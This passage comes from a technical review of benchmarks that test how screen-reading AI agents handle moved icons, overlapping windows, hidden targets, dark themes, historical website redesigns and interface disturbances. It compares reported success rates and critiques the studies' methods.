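Changing the icons' positions and sizes lowered GPT-4o's score by 6.9 percentage points (12%), Gemini's by 8.4 points (21%) and Llama's by 17.6 points (48%). In a separate test with GPT-4o, Lee and colleagues changed one setting at a time. Icon position had a larger effect than the size of the controls or a switch to French or Korean. The test did not cover device type or wallpaper, though an agent that reads only text can't see wallpaper.

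Icon position affects such an agent because rearranging the icons removed some apps from the home screen. GPT-4o often swiped to look for a missing app, though when Wikipedia was missing it sometimes tapped Walmart instead. Llama tended to tap an irrelevant visible app, which probably explains its larger loss. Searching also uses up steps. The task "open Calculator" allows only four, which is plenty when the icon is on the home screen but leaves little room for error when it isn't.

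Lee and colleagues also trained small screenshot-based agents on 210 human demonstrations, all on one phone model but with varied settings. When asked to find the "add a language" page, the agents succeeded more than 90% of the time in the training configurations but less than 60% in the test ones. Agents trained on 7 configurations succeeded at this task 23% of the time, compared with 53% for those trained on all 35. The researchers credit the greater variety, but the agents trained on 35 also had five times as many demonstrations, so the comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

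### Unfamiliar, covered and hidden targets

Moving a target can make a task harder for an agent in several ways. If the target is fully visible but in an unfamiliar place, only grounding becomes harder. If another window partly covers the target, some of the detail that identifies it is lost. If the target is hidden, the agent must also plan how to reveal it by scrolling, opening a menu or bringing a window forward.

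B-MoCA's moved icons mainly test whether an agent can find hidden targets, as do the smallest window and the maximised programs in OSWorld. OSWorld's moved window comes closer to testing whether an agent can handle a target in an unfamiliar place, although the numbered boxes remove most of the difficulty. WinDeskGround tests partly covered targets. Two other recent benchmarks isolate the remaining effects. *ScreenHaystack* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts the same target in different parts of the screen, and *IGG* (Kim, Son and Oh, 2026) hides the target until the agent takes a suitable action.

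### Overlapping windows in WinDeskGround

Zhao and colleagues collected 585 screenshots of real Windows programs, with instructions for 1,356 targets. Their software pastes these windows onto a desktop of 2560 by 1440 pixels and controls how many there are, how much of the target shows, and how closely the controls in other windows resemble it. It also places windows where people usually keep them, for example chat programs near the edge of the screen. Each test is a single click on a still image, so the measure is hit rate.

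The researchers first tested five open models by changing one factor at a time. When the target was fully visible, the number of windows on the screen, up to 12, made little difference to any of the models. UGround-7B, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and InfiGUI-G1-7B stayed at about 70% to 80%, OS-Atlas-7B stayed near 50%, and SeeClick, an older low-resolution model, stayed below 20%.

Partly covering the target reduced accuracy far more. The three leading models hit more than 75% of fully visible targets but fewer than 20% of those with only 30% to 50% showing, which left them at about the level of the weaker models.

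Windows with similar controls, such as a second "Login" button, barely affected the results on their own. But the software placed them behind the target's window, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this placement may understate the problem.

In a second experiment, the researchers raised all three factors together over five levels. At level 1, the target was fully visible among two to four windows. The table shows InfiGUI's results at the harder levels. With only one window open, InfiGUI hit more than 80% of targets.

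| Level | Windows | Share of target visible | InfiGUI hit rate | Targets with a correct bounding box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4–6 | 80–90% | 61.6% | 98.4% |
| 3 | 6–9 | 70–80% | 44.9% | 97.4% |
| 4 | 8–12 | 50–70% | 21.4% | 91.6% |
| 5 | 10–15 | 30–50% | 10–11% | 79.6% |

UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 59.8% at level 2, 40.2% at level 3 and about the same as InfiGUI at level 5.

The losses at levels 2 and 3 are surprisingly large, since a button with three-quarters of its area showing usually still has a visible centre to click. The covered part may hold the icon or the first letters of the label, and the similar windows contain a fully visible alternative. In one example, UGround had to click "Paste" in a menu that another window partly covered. Half the icon and some of the text were visible, but the model clicked a similar, uncovered icon elsewhere. Similar controls may therefore cause more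 errors when the target is hard to recognise.

Faulty labels account for only a small part of the decline. At level 5, human reviewers found a correct bounding box for about 80% of targets and more than one valid target in 15% of cases, yet the best models hit only about 11%. The scoring rule may even overstate the models' accuracy, because it counts any click inside the target's bounding box. If that box includes the covered part of the target, some of those clicks would land on the covering window in real use.

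Zhao and colleagues don't report how often people find the covered targets. They set the minimum visible share at 30% because people also became inconsistent below that level in informal checks. A person facing a half-covered button can bring its window to the front, but a benchmark of single clicks doesn't allow this.

### The same target in another part of the screen

Li and colleagues inserted small icons into ten high-resolution screenshots and moved each icon over a grid of 40 by 40 positions. With three icon styles, this made 48,000 tests per model. The icon and the instruction stayed the same across positions, so differences in results between positions mostly reflect where the target was.

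All five models had "blind zones", regions where they missed unusually often. UI-TARS-1.5-7B hit fewer than 80% of the icons in 63% of the grid squares, compared with 46% of the squares for GTA1-7B and 8% for Qwen3-VL-8B. The larger Qwen3-VL-32B fell below 80% in more squares than the 8B model did (46%), and its average hit rate in those squares was 19%.

The researchers tested real targets by shifting screenshots from ScreenSpot-Pro so that whatever left one edge reappeared at the opposite edge, which moved the target without shrinking or covering it. They defined each model's blind zone as the fifth of the grid where it performed worst. Moving targets into the blind zone lowered the hit rate by 17.6 percentage points on average, and by 28.8 points for UI-TARS-1.5-7B. Moving targets out of it raised the hit rate by 8.1 points. Shifts that kept the target on the same side of the boundary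 changed the hit rate by less than one point, so the shifting itself had little effect.

This is better evidence that position has an effect than the GUI-Perturbed zoom test, which moved and shrank the targets together. Li and colleagues mainly show blind zones, where a model might aim badly at everything near the right edge. That differs slightly from memorising positions, where a model might expect a search box at the top of the page and miss one at the bottom.

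Their figures also hint that a control may be harder to find in a part of the screen where it doesn't normally appear. UI-TARS-1.5-7B hit 40.9% of the ScreenSpot-Pro targets outside its blind zone, so a fall of 28.8 points would leave only about 12% for targets moved into the zone. It hit 30.6% of the targets that were already there, although the two groups contain different targets.

A typical move would have a much smaller effect. If targets and their new positions were spread evenly over the screen, 16% of targets would enter the blind zone and 16% would leave it. Using the averages above, the net loss would be 0.16 × (17.6 − 8.1), or about 1.5 points. This fits the result in GUI-Perturbed, where shuffling buttons lowered scores by about one point, with many gains and losses cancelling out.

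Uneven training data may cause the blind zones. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on artificial examples with no targets in one region of the screen, its accuracy over the whole screen was only 77.4%. Adding examples in that region raised it to 94.1%. The benefit was modest on real training data, where moving targets into the blind zones gave 61.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 60.4% for moving them at random.

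### Targets that appear only after an action

IGG contains 601 tasks in 16 imitations of familiar programs, such as Gmail and Figma. Each task ends with one click on a named target, but the agent must first make that target visible or usable. It has up to eight actions to do this. The table shows four of the seven kinds of obstacle. The human scores come from 15 people who attempted 21 of the tasks.

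| Obstacle | Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-5.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target is off the screen and needs scrolling | 15.0% | 86.2% | 93.3% |
| Target is in a closed menu, tab or panel | 26.0% | 87.5% | 95.6% |
| A pop-up covers the target and must be closed | 56.6% | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Something covers the target and must be dragged or resized | 1.7% | 40.0% | 88.9% |

Kim and colleagues then revealed the targets themselves and left only the final click to the model. Qwen3-VL-8B's score over all tasks rose from 30.8% to 81.9%. Telling the model which kind of action to use, but not where or how, raised the score only to 33.9%. The model could therefore recognise most of the targets once they were visible, but often failed to reveal them.

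The researchers describe this as a problem of execution, meaning that the model doesn't know where or how to act. Its failed runs also suggest a simpler problem, which is that it often didn't try the kind of action the task called for. It never scrolled in 207 of the 247 failed runs where the reference solution used scrolling, and it didn't drag in any of the 59 that called for dragging. Training on successful runs followed by reinforcement learning raised its score on 120 unseen tasks from 40.0% to 59.2%, whereas fine-tuning on altered pages in GUI-Perturbed brought no gain. IGG's training may have worked better because it taught the model actions that it had hardly used before.

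In IGG, Kim and colleagues also tested window size, using 127 tasks in which the target was hidden and the same solution worked at all five sizes. Qwen3-VL-8B scored between 39.4% and 48.0%, and did as well in a phone-sized window as in the default one. Size therefore made little difference when it did not change what the agent had to do. This supports the view that OSWorld's smallest windows caused trouble mainly by hiding controls.

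### Why the 2024 and 2026 results differ

Opening more programs halved the success rate in OSWorld but made little difference in WinDeskGround. Much of this difference comes from where the extra windows were. XLANG Lab maximised them over the program the agent needed, while Zhao and colleagues kept the target fully visible when they varied the number of windows. Covering a target removes information from the screenshot, whereas a window elsewhere on the desktop only adds distraction. When Zhao and colleagues did cover part of the target, the performance of their models fell by even more than the OSWorld agent's had.

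The benchmarks also measure different things. An OSWorld task requires many correct steps, and one covered window can stop the agent at the start. Each WinDeskGround test is one click and never requires the model to rearrange anything. A model could score 80% there and still fail a whole task because it doesn't enlarge a window.

Better models probably explain some of the difference too. GPT-4V with Set-of-Marks solved 11.8% of OSWorld tasks in 2024, while Steel.dev's leaderboard lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max at 86.1% on the repaired version. But the models tested in WinDeskGround are small, and their accuracy on screens with many windows is better evidence of specialised grounding training than of general desktop skill.

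No published study appears to have repeated the OSWorld window experiment with a leading current agent. The closest whole-task test is *AgentHijack*, which includes an example of its specially trained agent reopening a minimised window and continuing the task. GPT-5.5's results in IGG suggest that a current agent would reliably close a pop-up or scroll but might struggle to drag a window out of the way.

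The software around the model could avoid some of these problems. *OpenGCUA* (2026) points out that a screenshot of the full desktop shows only the visible arrangement of windows, which other programs may change while the agent is working. It recommends tying each observation and action to a chosen window. An agent given an image of only that window would not have to deal with other windows covering it, but would still need to scroll.

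### Dark theme and tablet layout in VenusBench-Mobile

In *VenusBench-Mobile*, Gong, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested phone agents that work from screenshots alone. They ran 20 tasks, each worth 5 percentage points, in a standard version and four variants. Two variants change the appearance, by using a dark theme or a tablet in landscape orientation. The other two change the instruction, by translating it into Chinese or rewording it.

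| Agent | Standard | Dark theme | Landscape tablet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 with UI-Venus-72B | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with UI-Venus-72B | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 25% | 30% | 15% |
| UI-Venus-72B | 15% | 15% | 5% |
| UI-Venus-7B | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 15% | 15% | 0% |
| Mobile-Agent-v3 with GUI-Owl-7B | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 10% | 10% | 10% |
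| Average | 19.4% | 19.4% | 11.1% |

The dark theme left the average unchanged, although GPT-5.1 solved two fewer tasks. The tablet lowered the average by 8.3 percentage points, or 43%. Seven of the nine agents did worse on the tablet and none did better, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because all nine attempted the same 20 tasks and several share a model.

Gong and colleagues attribute the fall to the agents' dependence on portrait phone layouts. But a landscape tablet also changes the resolution, the relative size of the controls and how much fits on the screen, so the unfamiliar layout is only one possible cause. Small targets could be another, as they were on 4K desktops.

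The paper's claim that even the strongest agents have "near-zero success under environment variations" needs care because it refers to the share of tasks that an agent solved in all five versions. That share was 15% for Gemini 3 Pro and 0% to 5% for the others, but Gemini solved 25% to 35% of the tasks in each version. An agent that solves 10% of tasks under standard conditions can't solve more than 10% in all five versions, and ordinary variation between runs lowers the figure further. Without five repeated runs of the standard version for comparison, it is unclear how much of the inconsistency comes from the changed screens.

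## One set of websites in six historical designs in the TimeWarp study

A website redesign usually changes more at once than a switch from phone to tablet. Menus move, buttons turn into icons, and details that used to fill several pages may end up on one. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) measured the effect by rebuilding three websites in six designs each and giving agents the same tasks in all of them. One agent that used Set-of-Marks screenshots solved 21.4% of the tasks in one design and 2.6% in another. Success rates varied much less for agents that read the pages as text.

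### Three sites with interchangeable front ends

The sites are an encyclopedia modelled on Wikipedia, a news site modelled on the BBC's and a shop modelled mainly on Amazon. Each site has one back end, which stores the content, and six front ends, which produce the pages. Versions 1 to 5 imitate designs from about 2000 to 2025, and the newest shop imitates Temu instead of Amazon. Only these five designs are historical. Version 6 is a control with a minimal theme that belongs to no period.

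Ishmam and Marino recreated the designs from archived snapshots, writing code in the style of each period, partly with AI coding tools. The archive had no article pages from the 2001 Wikipedia, so they extrapolated the design of those pages from the home page. They describe the results as close but inexact replicas.

The 231 goals, the articles and products, and the checks are the same in every version. One goal is to find how many sound bars cost less than $150. For all but two goals, a program compares the agent's final answer with a stored one, so the page design can't affect the scoring.

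The designs differ in navigation as well as in colours, fonts and layout. The oldest version of the encyclopedia has its search box at the bottom of the page, finds only exact titles and has no table of contents. The newest version of the news site hides its search box behind an icon, and the newest version of the shop shows pop-up advertisements. The three oldest versions of the shop put product details on separate pages, while the next two put them in tabs on a single page. Some of these differences, such as the exact-title search, change how the site works as well as how it looks.

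TimeWarp reports 20.7 to 34.7 interactive elements per shop page across the five historical shops. The variation is eightfold if the minimal version, which has 4.4, is included.

### Success rates in each version

The study tested six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Three read only text, and three also accept images. The table shows success rates before any training on these sites, with the gap between the best and worst versions in percentage points.

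| Agent | Input | v1 (oldest) | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 (newest) | v6 (minimal) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Accessibility tree | 20.7% | 22.0% | 24.6% | 27.5% | 19.4% | 23.9% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Set-of-Marks | 2.6% | 4.5% | 7.8% | 21.4% | 14.2% | 21.0% | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | Accessibility tree | 14.4% | 9.4% | 11.0% | 13.6% | 12.3% | 16.5% | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | Set-of-Marks | about 2% | 1.3% | 3.5% | 6.5% | 3.2% | 12.3% | 11.0 |
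| Gemma 3 12B | Accessibility tree | 19.7% | 15.2% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 15.8% | 21.7% | 6.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Set-of-Marks | 7.4% | 9.1% | 10.3% | 14.8% | 9.7% | 14.5% | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Accessibility tree | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | Accessibility tree | 29.1% | 28.5% | 28.8% | 31.7% | 24.9% | 29.5% | 6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Accessibility tree | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.6 |

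With Set-of-Marks, Qwen3-VL-8B's success rate was 88% lower on its worst version of the websites than on its best. It varied far less with the accessibility tree. Results were similar when agents received the page's HTML instead of the tree, with gaps of 4.8 to 7.4 points for the five models that solved any tasks.

The gaps for the text-reading agents may be mostly noise. The published percentages imply 103 test goals with three runs each per version. At a success rate near 20%, the best and worst of six identical versions could easily differ by 4 to 6 points by chance, but chance can't explain an 18.8-point gap. But Gemma's gap with Set-of-Marks is barely larger than its gap with the tree, so the evidence that visual agents are more sensitive comes mainly from the two Qwen models.

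Hidden content may explain part of the difference between the inputs. The tree lists the whole page, while the screenshot shows only a window of 1280 by 720 pixels, so a search box at the bottom of a long article is in the tree from the start but outside the screenshot. Ishmam and Marino found that several agents, especially visual ones, couldn't locate this box and clicked on things that weren't clickable. Hidden search boxes can't be the whole explanation, though, because the visual agents also did badly in the oldest shop, where their average with Set-of-Marks was below 3%, compared with about 20% in version 4.

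The results for plain screenshots are weak evidence about vision, because the agents had to identify each element by an ID number that a plain screenshot doesn't show, and they had no action for clicking by coordinates. The two Qwen models solved at most 1.3% of the tasks in any version, while Gemma solved 8.1% to 10.7%. Gemma may have earned some of its points by guessing, since some of the correct answers are just "yes", "no" or "two". Guesses would work equally well in every design, so its steady score isn't evidence of robustness. TimeWarp therefore doesn't test pixel-only agents in the usual sense, and it doesn't show how well a model such as UI-TARS-1.5-7B would perform.

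People scored 97.1% in every version, which Ishmam and Marino take as evidence that the design does not change how hard the tasks are. The procedure makes this less convincing. Participants first attempted each task in one randomly chosen version, then repeated only the tasks they had failed, plus some harder ones, in all six. Ishmam and Marino apparently counted the remaining tasks as solved in every version. Participants had also already seen the tasks they repeated. The result suggests that people can use all the designs, but not that the designs take equal effort.

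### Training on one design and testing on others

Ishmam and Marino then trained the three text-only models to imitate successful runs, using the accessibility tree as input. The table shows how the choice of training versions affected Qwen3-4B.

| Versions in training | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| v1 | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
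| v5 | 13.6% | 18.8% | 15.5% | 16.8% | 20.1% | 17.8% |
| v1 to v5 | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |
| All six | 39.8% | 35.6% | 40.8% | 36.6% | 34.9% | 38.5% |

Training on the oldest design alone raised the text-reading agent's score by 1 point on that design and lowered it by 9 points on the newest. Scores on most of the other versions were lower than with no training. The agent had been fairly stable across designs before this narrow training made it sensitive to them. After training on version 1, all three models did worst on version 5, scoring 7.1% to 9.7%.

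The paper concludes that failure grows with the distance between designs. The results for training on version 1 fit this well, at least as far as version 5, but other results don't. After training on version 5, Qwen3-4B did better on version 2 than on versions 3 and 4. Llama, also trained on version 5, scored lower on version 5 (14.6%) than on any other version except version 1.

Training on versions 1 to 5 worked much better, including on the unseen version 6. But it used about five times as many runs, which could explain much of the improvement. Version 6 is also an easy test of an unseen design, because its pages are minimal and Qwen3-4B did best on it before training. Holding out version 5 instead would have better simulated a site's next redesign.

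Adding version 6 to the training set raised Qwen3-4B's score on that version by 8.8 points, but it also raised the scores on versions 1 and 3, which were already in the training set, by about as much. The same addition lowered Qwen3-4B Thinking's scores on all six versions. Retraining may therefore shift scores by several points for reasons unrelated to the new design, and the paper doesn't report repeated training runs that would show how much.

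Training on one version after another worked less well than training on a mix of them. When Ishmam and Marino trained Qwen3-4B and Llama on version 6 and then on version 1, performance on version 6 fell. *Continual GUI Agents* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem for grounding with reinforcement learning. The researchers use rewards that discourage a model from relying too much on fixed coordinates or element sizes, and they report better results than existing methods as new kinds of software and resolutions are introduced.

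### Reusing one plan in every version

Recording runs by hand in six versions of a site is slow. Ishmam and Marino's method, TimeTraj, needs human work only once per goal. AI models draft a plan, a person corrects it, and OpenAI's GPT-5 then follows it in every version. In a trial with 20 goals, correcting a plan took 27 seconds per goal, compared with almost two minutes for ordinary annotation.

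GPT-5 succeeded in 757 of 768 attempts (98.6%), so the method produces plenty of training data. The result doesn't show that GPT-5 can handle any design, because the planning models receive the correct answer and the example plan in the paper ends with the reply the agent should give.

A small model then learns to reproduce GPT-5's reasoning, plan and notes for later steps as well as its action. Training this way on all six versions raised Qwen3-4B's average from 20.4% to 37.7% and Llama's from 0.7% to 27.0%, but Qwen3-4B Thinking's fell from 28.8% to 27.4%.

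Training on varied designs didn't produce these gains by itself. When Qwen3-4B learned to imitate only the actions, it averaged 19.5% after training on version 6 and 18.5% after training on all six. Adding the reasoning raised the average to 27.4%, and adding the plans and notes raised it to 37.7%. The training mainly made the model better at the tasks in general. Its gap between versions grew from 4.6 to 5.9 points, though as a share of its best score the gap fell from 20% to 14%.

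Ishmam and Marino also report that the flip rate, the share of goals that the agent solves in at least one version and fails in at least one other, fell from 75.3% to 63.8%. They attribute such flips to the version, but the study has no baseline of repeated attempts on an unchanged site. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving a goal, six independent attempts on an unchanged site will include both a success and a failure 97% of the time.

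In TimeWarp, LoRA at ranks 4, 8 and 16 did much worse than training all the model's weights. The failed fine-tuning in GUI-Perturbed also used LoRA, so this result supports Wang and colleagues' suspicion about their training recipe, though the tasks differ. Neither study shows whether training all the weights on many designs would help visual agents, since TimeWarp trained only text-reading ones.

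### Longer paths and unfamiliar looks

The main weakness of testing agents with a whole-site redesign is that it can change the number of steps in a task. In TimeWarp, the search icon on the newest news site adds a click to each search, and the newest shop has a pop-up that takes an extra click to close. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time and never recovers from a mistake will complete 35% of ten-step tasks but only 25% of thirteen-step tasks.

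With Set-of-Marks, the visual agents did much worse in version 1 of the shop than in version 4. Crowding is unlikely to explain the difference, because version 1 has about 24 interactive elements per page and version 4 has 25. Version 1 has a dated look and also spreads product details over separate pages, and either could be responsible.

Ishmam and Marino report path length but don't control for it. They plot the number of steps Qwen3-4B took against its success rate and find that higher success tends to go with shorter runs. However, run length is partly a result of failure, because an agent that gets stuck often keeps acting until the 30-step limit. A proper control would find the shortest route to each goal in each version and compare only versions with equally long routes. GPT-5's runs could provide rough estimates of the shortest routes for the training goals, although a plan that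 contains the answer may encourage shortcuts.

In version 1, Qwen3-VL-8B had a success rate of 2.6% with screenshots and 20.7% with the accessibility tree. This comparison partly controls for path length, because the sites were the same. Longer paths are unlikely to be the main cause of the low screenshot score, since they should have made the accessibility tree score very low too. Unfamiliar looks and content outside the screenshot better explain most of the loss with screenshots.

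Studies that keep the navigation fixed separate these causes more cleanly. In OpenApps, Ullrich and colleagues changed the colour theme but left every route unchanged. UI-TARS-1.5-7B still failed in the dark theme, so a change in appearance alone can cause failure.

*WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova et al., 2026) tests smaller changes. In 82 of its 87 altered tasks, only one control or the colour theme changes. The instruction and the success check stay identical. For example, an agent may have to type a date into a field instead of picking it from a calendar. The researchers acknowledge that even this can change the number of actions a task takes. The leaderboard includes screenshot-only agents, but it combines the original and altered tasks in one score, so it doesn't yet show how much any change lowers performance.

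A progress report by Ge, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *WebEvolve*, offers weak evidence that changed workflows cause more failures than moved buttons. Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded in 96.3% of tests on an imitation of Amazon. All 11 failures involved a changed workflow, and none involved a moved button. But in at least one of them, the agent had reached the shopping cart, and a faulty check rejected the run because the page's address did not contain the word "basket".

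Real software could provide fairer comparisons. *SKILL.nb* (2026) shows the same project page in three releases of GitLab, a platform for software development. The history of changes is one click away in all three, but the control or its position differs. In release 15.7, a user clicks the number of commits (saved changes). Releases 16.11 and 18.9 have a "History" button instead, in a different place in each.

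## Visual changes compared with delays, traps and misleading text in the RealGUINoise study

Slow loading, interruptions and mislabelled buttons on real websites may each hurt an agent's performance more than an unfamiliar theme does. Wu and colleagues compared such problems in one experiment. Visual disturbances reduced the number of tasks solved by a relative 16.0%, the smallest drop of any category, while timing problems reduced it by 35.3%. But the visual category includes pop-ups and other added content as well as changes in appearance, and the few separate results suggest that the added content hurt performance more.

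### Paired tasks and seven agent frameworks

The benchmark has 207 tasks, 172 on the web and 35 on phones. For the web tasks, the researchers saved copies of pages from sites such as Google, the BBC and Amazon, then edited their code to add a disturbance. For the phone tasks, they modified the source code of five open-source Android apps. Each task has an undisturbed and a disturbed version, with the same instruction and success criteria.

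Seven agent frameworks attempted the tasks, five on the web and two on phones. A framework is the software that passes the state of the screen to a model and carries out the model's commands. Six of the seven used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while Claude Computer Use ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had three attempts at each version of a task, with at most ten steps per attempt. GPT-5.5 graded the attempts, and a task counted as solved if any of them succeeded.

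### Task completion by category

Every framework solved fewer tasks with the disturbances. The success rate of Self-Operating Computer, the strongest framework, fell from 85.6% to 71.4%, a relative drop of 16.6%. OpenManus had the smallest relative drop (13.8%), and AppAgent, a phone agent, had the largest (78.6%).

| Category | What the disturbance affects | Examples | Relative drop in tasks solved |
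|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | When information appears | Slow loading, sudden redirects, incoming calls | 35.3% |
| Logical | What the content seems to mean | Misleading labels, regional dialect | 26.7% |
| Behavioural | How the interface responds | CAPTCHA tests, sideways scrolling, menus that open on hover | 23.1% |
| Visual | How the interface looks | Small text, blur, cookie banners | 16.0% |

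This ranking depends partly on how severe the researchers made each disturbance. The temporal category includes an error page in place of the requested content and a "retry" button that leads back to the same error, both of which are closer to outages than to delays. On phones, incoming calls and pop-up notifications each reduced the success rate to zero. But in a small set of phone tasks that Gong and colleagues disrupted with calls, crashes, failed operations and pop-ups, an agent that used Gemini 3 Pro for planning still solved 75%.

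The ten-step limit also hurts agents less when only the appearance changes. Closing a notification or waiting for a page uses up a step, but a new colour scheme doesn't in itself add steps to the task.

The ranking may also depend on how the results are averaged. Losses under visual disturbances range from 6.2% to 62.5% across the seven agents, and their simple average is 22.8%, almost the same as the 23.1% for behavioural disturbances. The 16.0% figure presumably pools all solved tasks, which gives more weight to agents that solved many. Wu and colleagues report losses by agent only for the visual category, so it is unclear whether visual disturbances would still rank last if every agent counted equally.

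*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark, gives a similar estimate for visual changes that don't include pop-ups. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 149 tasks across ten purpose-built websites. A script checked whether each agent had passed certain points in the task. The table shows averages across the eight models.

| Condition | Checkpoints passed | Relative drop |
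|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 53.9% | |
| Redundant and decoy elements in the page code | 49.8% | 7% |
| Actions that fail at random 35% of the time | 46.1% | 14% |
| Text resized, elements rotated and moved | 45.8% | 15% |
| Pop-ups | 43.0% | 20% |
| Some buttons need a double click, and the page explains this | 31.3% | 42% |
| Some buttons need a double click, with no explanation | 26.2% | 51% |

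Agents performed far better on visually distorted pages than when the rule for clicking changed. But the visual changes did about as much harm as a 35% chance that any given action would fail. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 55.0% to 41.6% under the visual changes, a relative drop of 24%, and did slightly better with pop-ups (42.3%). The visual changes might hurt a pixel-only agent more, since the agents tested also received the page's HTML. However, the changes included rotated controls, which few real websites have.

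Both studies suggest that timing problems or unfamiliar rules can hurt agents' performance more than changes in appearance. Neither can establish a general ranking, because a longer delay or a stronger distortion could reverse the order.

### The action difference rate

Although visual disturbances had the smallest effect on task completion, they changed the agents' sequence of actions the most. Wu and colleagues measure this with the action difference rate, which they adapted from a standard measure of errors in speech recognition. They treat each step as a combination of the screen before the action, the action itself and the screen after it. GPT-5.5 then lines up the disturbed run with the undisturbed one, ignoring details that don't matter to the task, and counts the differences:

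action difference rate = (S + D + I)/N

S is the number of steps the agent replaced, D is the number it left out, I is the number it added, and N is the length of the undisturbed run.

Suppose an agent normally needs four steps to find a price: it clicks the search box, types the product's name, opens the right result and reports the price. With smaller text, it opens a wrong result, goes back, scrolls, opens another wrong result and goes back before it finds the right one. It has added five steps, so its rate is 5/4, or 1.25. A second agent clicks the search box and then stops. It has left out three steps, so its rate is 3/4, or 0.75, which is lower than the first agent's even though only the first agent completed the task.

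A high rate can therefore indicate recovery. Self-Operating Computer had the highest average rate (1.34) and solved the most tasks under disturbance, while AppAgent had the lowest (0.79) and solved the fewest. Wu and colleagues suggest that Self-Operating Computer kept looking for its target and revising its actions, whereas AppAgent often stopped early.

The average rate was 1.15 for visual disturbances, compared with 1.06 for temporal, 0.96 for logical and 0.80 for behavioural ones. But only two of the seven agents, OpenManus and Mobile-Agent-E, had their highest rate under visual disturbances. Claude Computer Use had its lowest rate under visual disturbances, at 0.67, and its highest under logical ones, at 1.79.

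OpenManus received no screenshots in this experiment, only messages and text from its tools. Its visual rate was still 1.10, so something other than the look of the page must have changed its actions. Banners and embedded pages may have altered the text it received, or the agent may have taken different routes on different attempts, as agents often do on an unchanged screen. Comparing pairs of undisturbed runs would show how much of the rate comes from such variation, but the study doesn't report this comparison.

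The missing baseline also makes it hard to interpret the average rate of 0.81 among pairs of runs that both succeeded. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that disturbances change how agents work even when they don't change the outcome. That may be true, but two successful runs on the same undisturbed page could also differ considerably. The rate also depends on task length, since one extra step adds 0.5 for a two-step task and only 0.1 for a ten-step task.

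### Appearance changes and added content

Many disturbances in the visual category, such as cookie banners and automatic translation, aren't strictly changes of appearance. One is a transparent layer that intercepts clicks without changing how the page looks. The phone disturbance called "overlay" is a change of appearance, because it only dims the screen with a translucent dark layer.

| Type of change | Disturbances | Separate results |
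|---|---|---|
| Colour and sharpness | Grayscale blur, night washout, inverted colours, low-contrast text, dimmed phone screen | Almost no loss from grayscale blur or night washout |
| Text style | New font, smaller text, tighter spacing, heavy shadow | With shadow, action difference rate of 0.24 in successful runs |
| Phone layout | Smaller text and controls, rotation to landscape | None published |
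| Added content | Cookie banner, autoplaying video, embedded page, pop-up with a tiny close button, full-screen promotion | Embedded page eliminated every success; with the tiny close button, action difference rate of 1.60 in successful runs |

The contrast between the first and last rows suggests that agents tolerate altered colours much better than content that gets in the way. But the rows are mostly extreme results that Wu and colleagues chose to mention, and the disturbances without published figures could fall anywhere in between. They give no separate completion figures for smaller web text, inverted colours or low contrast, the disturbances most comparable to those in the earlier studies of zoom and themes.

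Grayscale blur is also closer to image corruption than to a setting a user would choose. The near-zero loss rests on only a few tasks, so it is weak evidence that the agents are immune even to blur. If the agents had twelve successes on the undisturbed versions and blur had a 10% chance of ruining each one, they would still keep all twelve 28% of the time.

The phone results give some bound on the effects of smaller controls and rotation. Each phone agent solved 14 of the 35 undisturbed tasks. Under visual disturbances, Mobile-Agent-E lost 12.5% of its successes (one in eight) and AppAgent lost 62.5% (five in eight). Because each agent had 14 successes in total, these percentages are possible only if each had solved eight tasks in the visual category. Mobile-Agent-E therefore went from eight to seven, and AppAgent from eight to three.

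Mobile-Agent-E had a net loss of one task under smaller controls, rotation, dimming and full-screen promotions. AppAgent lost five, but any of the four disturbances could be responsible. Calls, notifications and a keyboard disturbance caused its remaining losses, reducing its successes from six to none.

### Clicking coordinates and choosing elements

Some of the seven frameworks choose a target by giving the coordinates of a point on the screen, while others choose an element from a list or a numbered screenshot. The agents that gave coordinates lost less performance under visual disturbances.

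| Framework | Main input | How it chooses a target | Relative drop under visual disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use | Screenshot | Coordinates | 6.6% |
| Self-Operating Computer | Screenshot | Coordinates | 10.1% |
| Mobile-Agent-E (phone) | Screenshot with detected text and icons | Coordinates | 12.5% |
| WebVoyager | Marked screenshot and element text | Element | 20.0% |
| Browser-Use | Screenshot and page structure | Element | 41.4% |
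| AppAgent (phone) | Labelled screenshot and element list | Element | 62.5% |
| OpenManus | Text from tools | Tool command | 6.2% |

This is surprising, because a list of elements should protect an agent from changes in colour or font. In TimeWarp, for instance, agents that read the accessibility tree were generally steadier across designs than those that used marked screenshots. The added content in the visual category could explain the difference. An embedded page adds links and buttons that may clutter the list, and the list may still include controls that a banner covers. Wu and colleagues similarly suggest that structured information helps only while it matches the screen. If the added content is the cause, we can infer little from the result about how element-selecting agents would handle a dark theme.

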